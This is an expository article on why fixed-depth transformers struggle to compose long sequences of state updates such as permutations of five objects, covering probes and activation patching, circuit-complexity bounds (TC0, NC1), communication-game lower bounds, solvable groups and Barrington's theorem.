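# Depth limits on composing state updates in transformers

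## What does it mean to compose state updates, and why does depth matter?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, called its depth. The depth is the same whether the input has ten words or ten thousand. Many inputs describe a sequence of changes, such as pieces moving on a chessboard, a program reassigning its variables, or people handing things to one another. To report the final state, the transformer must combine all those changes within its fixed depth.

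For an example small enough to work by hand, suppose five objects, A to E, are in a row and we make four swaps, each exchanging the objects in two positions.

| Update | Positions exchanged | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | A B C D E |
| a_1 | 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| a_2 | 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| a_3 | 2 and 4 | C D E B A |
| a_4 | 1 and 2 | D C E B A |

Each row in the right-hand column is a state, the condition of the tracked world after the updates read so far. We write s_t for the state after t updates. Each swap is an update, a rule that turns any state into another. "Exchange positions 1 and 2" applies to all 120 orderings of five objects, so we can merge two updates without knowing which row they will act on. For example, doing a_1 and then a_2 moves the object in position 1 to position 5, the one in 5 to position 3, and the one in 3 to position 1. A single map with the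 same effect as several updates is their composition, written with the earliest update on the left, as in a_1 a_2. Because the starting row is always the same, the composition of all the updates so far determines the state, and s_4 = a_1 a_2 a_3 a_4 can denote either the state or the composition.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses the term "state tracking" for any task in which a text gives a sequence of updates and the reader must work out the resulting state of the world. In one of its examples, five people trade coins, which has the same structure as reordering the row of five objects. Mathematicians call the abstract task of computing the product of a sequence of elements of a group a word problem. A group here is a collection of reversible updates that contains every composition of its members. The group of all 120 orderings of five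 objects is called S5, and *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) compares its word problem to the fairground game of cups and balls.

Composition is associative, so neighbouring updates can be grouped in any way. For example, we can compute a_3 a_4 without knowing the first two swaps. It sends the object in position 1 to position 2, the one in position 2 to position 4, and the one in position 4 to position 1. Applying this map to C B E D A, the row that a_1 a_2 produces, gives D C E B A, as before.

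Composition is not commutative, so the order of the updates matters. If a_2 is applied before a_1 and the rest stay as they are, the row ends as D E A B C. Some pairs, such as a_2 and a_3, can be swapped without changing the result because they affect different positions, but a method that ignores order will get the other pairs wrong.

One property of the final row, its parity, does not depend on the order of the updates. Any rearrangement can be built from swaps, and the number of swaps needed to produce a given rearrangement is either always even or always odd. Both D C E B A and D E A B C are even, since each took four swaps. A long product is odd if it contains an odd number of odd updates, and even otherwise, so counting the odd updates is enough to find its parity. For five objects, knowing the parity narrows the possible answers from 120 to 60 but does not determine the final row.

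### How a transformer moves information

A transformer receives its input as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Here, each swap is one token. Every token position has its own vector, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the sum of the original encoding and everything the layers have added so far.

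A layer has two parts. Attention fetches information from the vectors at other positions. In a causal transformer, the type used for generating text, it reaches the current position and earlier ones, never later ones. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately, then transforms what is there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the whole step, leaving out a rescaling operation, as

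h_l = h_(l-1) + Attn_l(h_(l-1)) + MLP_l(h'_l),

where h_l is the residual stream after layer l and h'_l is the stream once attention has made its addition. The subscript inside the attention term matters most here. Attention at layer l reads the stream as layer l-1 left it, at every position. If layer l computes a result at position 3, then position 4 can read that result at layer l+1 or later, and no sooner. All positions pass through layer l side by side, and within one pass nothing travels from a high layer back to a low one.

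### One update per layer

The most literal way to follow the row is to compute each state from the previous one, s_t = s_(t-1) a_t. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) call this the sequential algorithm in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* and describe what each layer would have to hold. Position 1 begins with a_1, which amounts to s_1 because the starting row is fixed. At layer 1, attention at position 2 fetches s_1 and the MLP combines it with a_2 to give s_2. Position 3 goes through layer 1 at the same time, before s_2 is available, so it has to keep a_3 until layer 2.

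| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | s_1 | a_2 | a_3 | a_4 |
| After layer 1 | s_1 | s_2 | a_3 | a_4 |
| After layer 2 | s_1 | s_2 | s_3 | a_4 |
| After layer 3 | s_1 | s_2 | s_3 | s_4 |

Each state is computed one layer above the previous one, so a model with L layers can compute states only up to s_(L+1). Composing four swaps takes three layers. GPT-3, a language model with 96 layers, could reach the 97th state only if it used every layer for the task. A longer input adds positions, but the number of layers stays the same.

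Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) gave an early version of this argument in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*. A transformer can store a location or the value of a variable, but every change pushes the stored information up a layer until there are none left. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) add, in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, that updates limit the model even before it runs out of layers. Once layer 2 has computed s_3, layers 1 and 2 cannot use that state at any later position.

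A recurrent neural network does not have this limit, because it applies the same layer again at each token, feeding in the previous state along with the new update. After a thousand swaps it has applied that layer a thousand times, so its chain of computation grows with the input even though it has only one layer. Merrill and colleagues found that a one-layer recurrent network learned to compose permutations, while transformers with a fixed number of layers did not. Recurrent networks are slower to train, however, because they must process the tokens of a training text in order, whereas a transformer can process them all at once.

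Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*. They trained eight-layer models on sequences of 32 updates and tested them on sequences of 256, where each update either swapped two of five objects or changed nothing. An ordinary transformer gave the right final order 0.85% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among the 120 possible orders. A version that passed the output of its upper four layers on to the next token reached 97%, and fell to chance when that connection was removed. Because the test sequences were eight times as long as the training ones, the ordinary transformer may have failed either because it had too few layers or because it learned a method that did not carry over to longer inputs.

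The derivation also has a gap, because it limits only the strategy of building each state from the one before, and a transformer can use others. An assignment such as x = 5 discards whatever x held before, so for a run of plain assignments the network only has to find the last one, and attention is good at looking things up in earlier text. Mozer and colleagues allow for this, and also for worlds that split into separate parts. If two characters in a story move independently, the layers can process their two chains of updates in parallel, so the depth needed depends on the longer chain rather than the total number of moves. Composing swaps is associative, so the network can combine a_3 and a_4 before it has computed s_2. A scan that combines neighbouring blocks in this way needs far fewer layers than one per update, though complexity theory still limits what any fixed depth can do.

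Conditional updates are harder to compose. Fan and colleagues trained models on made-up programs of 100 statements, including lines like "if x equals 4, add 1 to y", whose effect depends on a value that earlier conditionals may have changed. Such a line is still a map from states to states and still composes associatively, but the composed map has to cover every value x might have, whereas a rearrangement of five objects needs only five destinations. With three variables, a four-layer transformer scored 33.7% and a recurrent variant scored 99.1%. Doubling the ordinary transformer to eight layers raised its score to 47.4%, but with five variables its score fell from 37.5% to 29.1% when depth doubled. These results don't look like a steady gain of one update for each added layer, but they don't refute the one-update-per-layer picture either, because eight layers is still very few for 100 statements.

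### Probes and patching

We can't tell from a trained network's answers alone whether it follows the table above or some other scheme. Papers on this topic repeatedly use two methods to look inside the network.

A linear probe is a classifier that takes the residual stream at some position and layer as its input. The experimenter trains it to predict a quantity, say s_3, on one set of sequences and tests it on another. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, but the network may not use it. A poor score doesn't prove that the information is absent, as Barez and colleagues warn, because the network may store it in a form that the probe cannot decode.

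Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its internal vectors. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure, which is to run the network on one input and save its internal vectors, then run it on a slightly different input while overwriting chosen vectors with the saved ones, and see whether the output changes. For the five objects, the clean input could be the four swaps above, and the corrupted input could be the same list with a_1 exchanging positions 1 and 4 instead, which leads to A D E B C. If the network follows the sequential table, copying the clean vector at position 2 after layer 1 into the corrupted run returns the answer to D C E B A, because that vector holds s_2 and everything later builds on it. Copying the clean vector at position 1 after layer 1 instead leaves the answer at A D E B C, because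 no later layer uses that vector, even though a probe would easily read s_1 at that position at every layer.

Copying clean vectors into a corrupted run can show that they are sufficient for the right answer, while copying corrupted vectors into a clean run can show that the originals were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. When two parts of a network carry the same information, either may be sufficient and neither may be necessary. Patching also reveals only what differs between the two inputs. The clean and corrupted lists here both contain four swaps, so both final rows are even, and patching between them can't show where a network stores parity.

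### Outdated states and partial products

If the sequential table stops after its second layer, no position holds s_4, even though all four swaps are in the input. Position 3 holds s_3, and position 4 still holds only a_4.

If such a network answers C D E B A, it has given an outdated state: one that was correct before one or more of the updates already read. Another network might have combined the recent swaps and never joined them to the early ones. It would then hold a_3 a_4, a partial product, meaning the composition of only some of the updates read. Applied to the starting row, a_3 a_4 gives D A C B E, an arrangement the objects were never in. (Strictly, an outdated state is a partial product too, the kind that begins with a_1 and has no gaps.)

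The answer C D E B A misplaces only C and D, the objects that the last swap moved. The answer D A C B E correctly places B and D, which the first two swaps did not move, but misplaces the other three. With enough sequences, an experimenter could use the answers to tell the two errors apart.

They are harder to tell apart inside the network. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to the residual stream persists unless a later layer deletes it. A probe may therefore find s_2 in a network that has gone on to compute s_4 correctly, so finding an outdated state in the stream doesn't prove that the network ran out of layers.

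How many updates can a transformer of a given depth compose? How do trained transformers compose them, and what does the final position hold when the sequence is too long for them? The answers may differ between the worst possible sequence, a small network trained only on swaps, and a large language model reading a story, where most sentences move nothing and some simply state where things are.

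## What can a fixed number of layers compute at all?

Researchers compare transformers with Boolean circuits to find limits that hold for every strategy a transformer might use, not just for building each state from the one before. Boolean circuits are a simpler model of computation that complexity theorists have studied for decades. A circuit is a network of gates without loops, in which each gate reads bits from the input or from earlier gates and outputs one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its circuit depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Each circuit has a fixed number of input bits, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length n.

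Complexity classes sort problems by how fast the circuits that solve them must grow with n. In the three classes below, circuit size may grow at most polynomially, or no faster than some fixed power of n.

| Class | Gates | Circuit depth | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | NOT, plus AND and OR with any number of inputs | constant | Does any update exchange positions 1 and 2? |
| TC0 | threshold gates with any number of inputs | constant | Does the list contain an odd number of swaps? |
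| NC1 | NOT, plus AND and OR with two inputs | proportional to log n | Is a formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) true? |

If each update comes with a bit that is 1 when the update exchanges positions 1 and 2, a single OR gate over those bits computes whether any update makes that exchange, so the problem is in AC0.

A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1 or, in the other version, if at most k are. Suppose each of four updates is either a swap, marked 1, or a do-nothing update, marked 0. The parity is odd if exactly one or three of the bits are 1. Four threshold gates test "at least 1", "at most 1", "at least 3" and "at most 3", two AND gates join these into "exactly 1" and "exactly 3", and an OR gate combines those to give the parity. This design uses seven gates and has a circuit depth of three. For 1,000 updates, it uses 1,501 gates, and the circuit depth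 is still three. AC0 circuits can't compute parity once n is large.

Two-input gates can also compute parity, but they need more rounds. They combine the bits in pairs, then keep combining the results in pairs, so 1,024 bits take ten rounds. Trees of two-input gates with depth proportional to log n can similarly replace any threshold gate, so every problem in TC0 is also in NC1.

Nobody knows whether constant-depth threshold circuits can solve every problem in NC1. The formula problem in the table is NC1-complete, as Chiang (2024) notes in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, which means that a simple translation turns any other NC1 problem into it. If these circuits could evaluate every formula, they could solve everything in NC1, and TC0 would equal NC1. Composing rearrangements of five objects is also NC1-complete, which makes it the standard hard case for state tracking.

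### Turning a transformer into a circuit

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that constant-depth threshold circuits can compute everything a fixed-depth transformer can. The proof assumes that the number of layers and the width are the same for all inputs, and that every number inside the network has O(log n) bits, where n is the input length. The residual stream vector at each position therefore also fits in O(log n) bits.

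A vector of c log n bits has only 2^(c log n) = n^c possible values, so a circuit of polynomial size can contain a complete lookup table for any function of one such vector. The circuit has an AND gate for each possible value, which outputs 1 when the input matches it, and an OR gate for each output bit, which combines the AND gates for the values where that bit is 1. Counting the NOT gates at the start, the circuit has depth three, however complicated the function. For n = 1,024 and c = 2, a vector has 20 bits and the table has about a million rows. Such a circuit would be impractical to build, but polynomial size is enough for the proof.

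Attention at position i compares its own vector h_i with each vector h_j, and gets a positive score for each pair. Its output is the weighted average

output_i = sum over j of (score(i, j) / Z_i) × h_j, where Z_i = sum over j of score(i, j).

The circuit computes this in stages, and works on all positions at once.

| Stage | Method | Circuit depth |
|---|---|---|
| Score for each pair of positions | lookup table on two vectors | 3 |
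| Total score Z_i | sum of n numbers | D |
| Each h_j multiplied by its share of the total | lookup table | 3 |
| Weighted average | sum of n numbers | D |
| MLP, with everything else the layer does at one position | lookup table | 3 |

The lookup tables need only AND, OR and NOT gates. The sums need threshold gates, because a sum depends on n numbers at once and a table for all of them would be exponentially large. Each number is stored as in scientific notation, with leading digits and an exponent. Because the exponent has only O(log n) bits, its value is at most polynomial in n, so the circuit can write each number out in full as an integer with polynomially many digits. Adding n such integers exactly is known to be in TC0. The circuit then cuts the total back to O(log n) bits, losing some accuracy as ordinary computer arithmetic does.

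One layer therefore adds 9 + 2D to the circuit depth, where D is the constant depth needed to compute a sum. Looking up the initial vectors adds 3, so a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2D)L. For a 96-layer model this is 867 + 192D, however many swaps the input lists. The argument works for any weights, so better training can't let the model compute anything outside TC0.

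### What the assumptions do

This proof uses limited precision to keep the tables polynomial in size and to stop the written-out integers from growing too long. Merrill and Sabharwal consider O(log n) bits realistic because that is enough for a number to point to any position in the input, but too few for one vector to store an entire long input. Earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation relied on unlimited precision.

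Real models use a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32, at every input length. The TC0 bound still applies under this tighter restriction, but the true limit may be lower. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports a proof that constant precision confines fixed-depth transformers to AC0, which would prevent them from computing even a function as simple as parity on long inputs. This result depends on how sums are rounded. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that all the numbers are added exactly and the total is rounded once, while the constant-precision proof assumes rounding after every addition, which can make a running total stop growing as more terms are added.

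Chiang instead allowed far more precision, with polynomially many bits per number. Both the tables and the written-out integers then become exponentially large, so the proof needs other tools. Threshold circuits of constant depth can add, multiply and divide numbers with polynomially many digits, and can multiply n of them together. For the sums, Chiang sorts the numbers into blocks of similar magnitude, adds each block exactly, and shows that only the largest block total and the sign of the next largest can affect the rounded result. Transformers with standard attention and this much precision therefore stay in TC0. So do those with no rounding at all, provided their final yes-or-no score is never closer to zero than 2^(−p(n)) for some polynomial p. Nobody computes with such precision, but the result rules out beating the limit by storing polynomially many bits in each number.

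The form of attention determines what the circuit must add up. Standard (softmax) attention gives each position a weight proportional to exp(x/τ), where x is its raw score and τ is a temperature. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) treats the forms that theorists study as settings of this temperature. As τ approaches zero, softmax attention becomes average-hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position, or splits it equally if several tie. In hard attention, a stricter form, each head reads a single position, so the circuit has nothing to add up, and AND and OR gates are enough.

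The first results covered hard attention, the strictest form. Hahn proved in 2020 that hard-attention transformers can't compute parity, and Hao, Angluin and Frank placed them in AC0 in 2022. These limits don't hold for ordinary transformers, because two layers of softmax attention can compute parity, as Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) point out in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith showed in 2022 that average-hard attention is bounded by the larger class TC0. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* then extended this bound to every form of attention, including softmax, since a lookup table can hold any scoring function. Chiang later removed the precision limit for average-hard attention, but only in networks without layer normalisation, the rescaling step inside each layer. Without rounding, each layer can multiply the number of bits by n, so the count after L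 layers is at most proportional to n^L times its starting value, which is polynomial when L is fixed.

The remaining assumption is about how the circuits for different input lengths are related. In a non-uniform family, they can be completely unrelated. No algorithm can decide, for every n, whether the nth computer program ever stops, but a non-uniform family can, because each length's circuit can have the correct answer built in. A uniform family rules this out by requiring a single program, with only O(log n) bits of working memory, to print the circuit for any n. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that their circuits can meet this condition if the functions inside each layer also need little memory. Strobl (2023) did the same for average-hard attention in *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits*. The strictest version, DLOGTIME uniformity, requires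 a program to answer questions about individual gates in O(log n) time. Merrill and Sabharwal proved this version for O(log n) bits of precision in a second paper, and Chiang's results all meet it.

Uniformity also gives an impossibility result that doesn't depend on a conjecture. In 1999 Allender proved that DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 circuits can't compute the permanent of a matrix, which adds up a product of entries for each way of pairing the rows with the columns. A fixed-depth transformer within these bounds therefore can't compute it for matrices of every size. But the permanent has little to do with state tracking, and nobody has a similar proof for composing swaps.

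All these bounds apply to a single forward pass, so they don't cover a model that writes down intermediate steps and reads them back. They also concern exact answers on inputs of unlimited length. A transformer that correctly composed every list of up to 1,000 swaps and failed on longer ones would not contradict them, because a family of circuits can treat any finite set of lengths as special cases.

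### Wider networks and blank tokens

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that widening the layers of a fixed-depth transformer doesn't take it out of TC0, as long as the width grows only polynomially with n. The lookup tables no longer work at this width, because a vector of n numbers has exponentially many possible values. But a transformer layer consists mostly of sums and products, which threshold circuits can compute directly in constant depth. Extra width adds gates side by side, without lengthening the path from input to output.

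The theorem requires that a program with O(log n) bits of working memory can produce the weights for each input length n. A network whose width changes with n needs different weights for each length, and without this condition those weights could contain built-in answers, as the circuits in a non-uniform family can. Even without the condition, the network would remain within non-uniform TC0.

Padding tokens are blank tokens added after the input to give the network more positions to work in. They don't let it compute anything outside TC0 either. If n² blank tokens are added to an input of length n, the size of the corresponding circuit is polynomial in n + n², which is still polynomial in n, and its depth doesn't change.

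Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, showed that fixed-depth transformers padded with polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in uniform TC0. They used average-hard attention and a slightly modified normalisation step. In their construction, each blank token stands for one combination of input positions. For example, to determine whether most pairs of updates in a list of 100 are identical, the network can use 10,000 blank tokens, one for each ordered pair. Each token checks its own pair, and the next layer counts the results. Any problem in TC0 can be described by a fixed number of such checks and counts, nested inside one another, and each level of nesting takes one layer.

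Because the match is exact, a padded transformer with some fixed number of layers can evaluate every formula exactly when uniform TC0 contains the formula problem. Proving that no such transformer exists would settle a famous open problem about circuits.

### The part that rests on a conjecture

Fixed-depth transformers are provably in TC0, but the claim that they can't solve NC1-complete problems depends on TC0 and NC1 being different. If the classes were equal, constant-depth threshold circuits could compose any number of swaps, and padded transformers with a fixed number of layers could simulate those circuits.

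Most complexity theorists expect the classes to differ, but a proof seems distant. In June 2026, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* still called it a central open problem to prove that some explicit problem needs more than polynomial size in TC0. No strong lower bounds are known even for threshold circuits of depth three. According to Chen and colleagues, the best known bounds for threshold circuits of depth d show that certain problems need about n^(1 + c^(-d)) wires, where c is a constant greater than 1. This number falls towards n as d grows. Simulating a single attention layer takes around n² wires, so these bounds can't rule out even a one-layer transformer.

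### A bound without the conjecture

Some limits on transformers follow from how little information attention can carry, and they hold whether or not the conjectures about circuits are true. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) showed that a single layer can't reliably compose two functions when their domain is larger than the layer's parameters. Chen and colleagues extended this kind of argument to decoders (causal transformers) with several layers.

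Their task is a chain of L lookups. The prompt contains L tables, z_1 to z_L, a starting value z_0, and a query w that supplies an extra number for each step after the first. The model must compute

i_1 = z_1(z_0), i_2 = z_2(w_1, i_1), and so on up to i_L = z_L(w_(L-1), i_(L-1)).

The prompt lists the tables in reverse order, from z_L to z_1, followed by the starting value and then the query. This order prevents the positions that hold z_1 from combining z_1 and z_2 in advance. They can attend to z_2, but the right entry of z_2 depends on w_1, which appears only at the end. Only the last position can attend to the whole query.

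A decoder with L + 1 layers solves the task easily by making one lookup after another, and it needs a width that grows only as a power of log n. With L layers the task becomes much harder. Let H be the number of attention heads in each layer, d the size of each head's vectors and p the number of bits per number. Chen and colleagues proved that no L-layer decoder can solve the L-step task if

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(-4L)),

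where n is the length of the prompt and L is at most roughly log log n. For any fixed L, removing one layer thus raises the required width from a power of log n to a power of n.

The proof treats the network as a communication game. Players stand in a line in the order of the prompt, each holding one table, the starting value or the query, and each layer is one round of messages. A player may question earlier players, and for every token it holds, it receives about 2Hdp bits from each of them. The earlier players then forget the question, just as attention leaves the vectors it reads unchanged. Round by round, the proof constructs a large set of possible early tables that produce exactly the same messages to everyone later in the line. After L rounds, the last player has received identical messages for two versions of z_L that require different answers, so it gets one of them wrong. The argument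 allows the MLPs to compute any function, so the limit comes entirely from how much information can pass between positions.

The bound is weak at practical sizes. For a two-layer decoder and a prompt of a million tokens, n^(2^(-8)) is about 1.06, whereas even a small model with 512 numbers per vector and 16 bits per number has Hdp above 8,000. The bound also compares L layers with L + 1 using a different task for each L, so it doesn't identify a single task that is hard for every fixed depth.

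The restriction to decoders is also essential. An encoder, in which every position sees the whole input, can solve the L-step task in about log L layers, because the query is available at every table from the start and the tables can be combined in pairs. Chen and colleagues also show that a comparable lower bound for encoders would imply a breakthrough in circuit complexity, so proving one faces the same difficulty as proving that TC0 differs from NC1.

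Later papers have built on the game. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) considers networks that mix standard attention with linear attention, which uses less compute and carries a fixed-size running summary along the sequence. Under a similar limit on width, L − 1 layers of standard attention can't solve the L-step task, even when 2^(3L²) layers of linear attention follow each one. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) uses the game to bound the width that constant-depth decoders need for a related task, iterated index.

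Tracking state through a long list of swaps differs from the lookup task, which has a few steps, each with a table that grows with the prompt, and presents the last step first. State tracking has many steps, each drawn from a small fixed set of updates and presented in the order in which they apply. The bound of Chen and colleagues does not cover such lists, so the case against composing them at a fixed depth still depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

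## Which sequences of updates are too hard for a fixed depth?

If TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't compose every list of rearrangements of five objects. A fixed number of layers is still enough to find the parity of any such list, or to compose rearrangements of three or four objects. The difference in difficulty comes from how the updates combine with one another.

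Every world with finitely many states gives rise to a word problem. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, describe such a world as a semiautomaton, which consists of a set of states, a set of input symbols, and a rule δ that gives the next state:

q_t = δ(q_(t-1), σ_t).

For a fixed symbol σ, this rule is an update, so running the semiautomaton means composing updates. For n states there are n^n possible updates, of which n! are reversible. If all the updates used are reversible, the updates they generate form a group. If some are not, such as the assignment x = 5, they form a monoid, which still contains every composition of its members and a do-nothing update, but may not contain an inverse for every member. Merrill and colleagues give the small example of a light switch, which has two updates, "flip" and "do nothing", and whose word problem is parity.

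The answer to a word problem can be either the whole product or a yes or no. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses the yes-or-no version, where the task is to decide whether the product is the identity, the update that changes nothing. This version suits complexity theory, whose classes consist of yes-or-no problems.

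### Three groups with sixty elements

Merrill and colleagues compare three groups that each have 60 elements. The three word problems therefore have the same number of different updates and the same number of possible answers, so any difference in difficulty must come from how the updates combine.

| Group | A world it describes | Commutative? | Solvable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | the minute hand of a clock | yes | yes |
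| A4 × Z5 | four objects in a row, rearranged by an even number of swaps, and a dial with five settings | no | yes |
| A5 | five objects in a row, rearranged by an even number of swaps | no | no |

In Z60, the product is the sum of the updates modulo 60. If 1,000 updates move the minute hand by a total of 29,415 minutes, it ends 15 minutes past its starting point. A threshold circuit can add n numbers in constant depth, and a lookup table can then give the remainder.

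The other two groups differ in their commutators. The commutator of two updates α and β is α β α^(-1) β^(-1), which means doing α, doing β, undoing α, and then undoing β. If α and β commute, the result is the identity, which changes nothing. Otherwise, it is some other update. The commutators of all pairs of updates generate a group, the commutators of that group generate another, and so on. A group is solvable if this process eventually leaves only the identity.

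For A4 × Z5, the first round leaves four elements: the identity and the three ways to swap the four objects in two separate pairs. These four commute with one another, so the second round leaves only the identity. For A5, the first round gives all 60 elements again, and so does every later round.

### A shortcut for three objects

S3, the group of all six orderings of three objects, is the smallest group that isn't commutative. It is solvable, and a constant-depth method can compose any number of its elements. Let "rotate" move every object one place to the right, with the last going to the front, so that A B C becomes C A B. Let "flip" exchange positions 2 and 3. Every ordering can be reached by zero or more rotations followed by at most one flip.

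The order of the two matters. Flipping and then rotating turns A B C into B A C, while rotating and then flipping gives C B A. But rotating to the left and then flipping also gives B A C. If r stands for a rotation and f for a flip, then

f r = r^(-1) f.

We can therefore move a flip past the rotation that follows it if we reverse that rotation's direction. If we move every flip to the end of the list, each rotation changes direction once for every flip that came before it. The product becomes r^k f^p, where p is 1 if the number of flips is odd and 0 if it is even. To find k, we count each rotation as +1 if an even number of flips came before it and −1 if an odd number did, and take the total modulo 3.

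| Update | flip | rotate | rotate | flip | rotate | flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips before it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Adds to k | | −1 | −1 | | +1 | |
| Row afterwards | A C B | B A C | C B A | C A B | B C A | B A C |

The signed total is −1, which means one rotation to the left, and the number of flips is odd. Rotating A B C to the left gives B C A, and flipping that gives B A C, the row in the last column. Without the signs, the three rotations would cancel and leave only a flip, which gives A C B.

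Li and colleagues sketch this shortcut in an appendix, but the relation they give for a flip a and a rotation b, ab = ba^(-1), can't be right. A flip is its own inverse, so the two would commute. The correct relation is ab = b^(-1)a, which is why the rotations need signs.

The method has two stages, however long the list is. In the first, all positions count the flips before them in parallel. In the second, the last position adds up the signed rotations. Liu and colleagues show that one transformer layer can compute parity by using attention to average over earlier positions and the MLP to determine whether the count is odd. In their construction, the MLP must store the remainder for every possible count, so its width grows in proportion to the length of the list.

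A4 works in a similar way. Each of its elements combines a turn of three objects with one of the double swaps, or with no swap. The first stage counts the turns modulo 3. If we move all the turns to the end, that count determines which double swap each later update becomes. The double swaps commute, so the second stage only has to count them modulo 2. The dial in A4 × Z5 needs one more counter, which can run in parallel. To handle all 24 orderings of four objects, we add a parity stage at the beginning.

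Liu and colleagues extend this to every solvable semiautomaton, including those with irreversible updates, using a theorem that Krohn and Rhodes published in 1965. The theorem breaks such a semiautomaton into simple parts, which are either counters that wrap around or memory units that hold the last value written to them. The parts form a chain in which each one reads the input and the states of the parts before it. The resulting transformer has depth O(|Q|² log |Q|), where Q is the set of states, and this bound doesn't depend on the length of the list.

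That bound grows with the number of states, but some worlds with many states need very few layers. Liu and colleagues consider a line of n squares with the updates "move left if possible" and "move right if possible". Two layers can track the position for any n and any number of moves if the network can also use max-pooling, which takes the largest of several values.

### Five objects can encode any formula

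Nobody knows a shortcut like this for five objects, and finding one would be surprising because of a theorem from the 1980s. Barrington (2019), in *NC1 and Barrington's Theorem*, recalls that his doctoral work began as an attempt to prove the weakness of programs that read one input bit at a time and remember only which of a fixed number of states they are in. According to Viola and Zhou (2009), in *Barrington's Theorem*, the conjecture at the time was that such programs would need more than polynomially many steps to decide whether most of their input bits are 1. Barrington, in *Bounded-width polynomial-size branching programs*, proved instead that they can solve every problem in NC1 with five states and polynomially many steps.

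The proof turns a formula into a list of instructions for rearranging five objects. Each instruction specifies one input bit and two updates, one to apply if the bit is 0 and the other if it is 1. Let α be a five-cycle, an update that moves all five objects around a single loop. The list encodes a formula F with α if the product of the selected updates is α whenever F is true and the identity whenever F is false.

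A formula that consists of one input bit needs one entry, which applies α if the bit is 1 and does nothing if it is 0. Larger formulas are built from smaller ones in three steps.

We can turn any five-cycle into any other by renaming the positions. To do this for a list of updates, we put the renaming before the first update and its inverse after the last. Each merges into the update next to it, so the list doesn't get longer.

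To encode NOT F, we encode F with α^(-1) and merge α into the last entry. The product is then α^(-1) α, the identity, if F is true, and α if F is false.

**AND.** We join four lists, which encode F with α, G with β, F with α^(-1) and G with β^(-1).

| F | G | Updates that remain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | none | identity |
| true | false | α α^(-1) | identity |
| false | true | β β^(-1) | identity |
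| true | true | α β α^(-1) β^(-1) | the commutator of α and β |

Barrington takes α = (1 2 3 4 5), which moves the object in position 1 to position 2, the one in position 2 to position 3, and so on, with position 5 going back to position 1. For β he takes (1 3 5 4 2). Starting from A B C D E, the four updates in the last row of the table give

E A B C D, then A C E D B, then C E D B A, then D C A E B.

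The object in position 1 has moved to 3, the one in 3 to 2, the one in 2 to 5, the one in 5 to 4, and the one in 4 to 1. The commutator is therefore (1 3 2 5 4). Because this is a five-cycle, the list for "F AND G" has the same form as the lists for F and G, and we can use it in a larger formula. We can build OR from the steps for AND and NOT, since F OR G is the same as NOT (NOT F AND NOT G).

In a commutative group, the last row of the table would also give the identity, so the product would not depend on F or G. In a solvable group, the construction might work for a few levels, but each level of AND needs commutators of the previous level's updates, and after a fixed number of rounds the only commutator left is the identity. In S5, other commutators remain after any number of rounds.

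Each AND makes the list at most four times as long, so a formula of depth d becomes a list of at most 4^d updates. For example, an AND of 1,024 bits, arranged as a tree, has depth ten and becomes a list of 4^10 = 1,024² = 1,048,576 updates. If the depth is c log₂ n, the list has at most n^(2c) updates. A transformer that could compose any list of rearrangements of five objects could therefore evaluate any formula of logarithmic depth, once the formula is translated into a list in which each update depends on just one input bit.

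The S5 word problem is also in NC1, because a circuit can combine the updates in pairs, as it does for parity, so the problem is NC1-complete. The A5 word problem is NC1-complete too, because a five-cycle is an even rearrangement and stays even when the positions are renamed. Huang and colleagues state the general theorem that the word problem of every finite non-solvable group is NC1-complete. Liu and colleagues conclude that, unless TC0 equals NC1, no transformer with O(log n) bits of precision, polynomial width and a depth independent of n can simulate a non-solvable semiautomaton at every sufficiently large length n.

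Viola and Zhou's version of the proof also shows that difficulty depends little on the number of states. To find out whether a formula is true, we only have to follow the object that starts in position 1, which ends in position 2 if the formula is true and in position 1 if it is false. Following one object among five positions takes only five states, yet its word problem is NC1-complete, whereas a single sum solves a clock with a million positions. (Liu and colleagues give 60 states as the smallest non-solvable case, which is right if each even ordering counts as a state.) Following only one object doesn't simplify the updates, because 24 of the 120 rearrangements send position 1 to position 3, and each moves the other objects differently.

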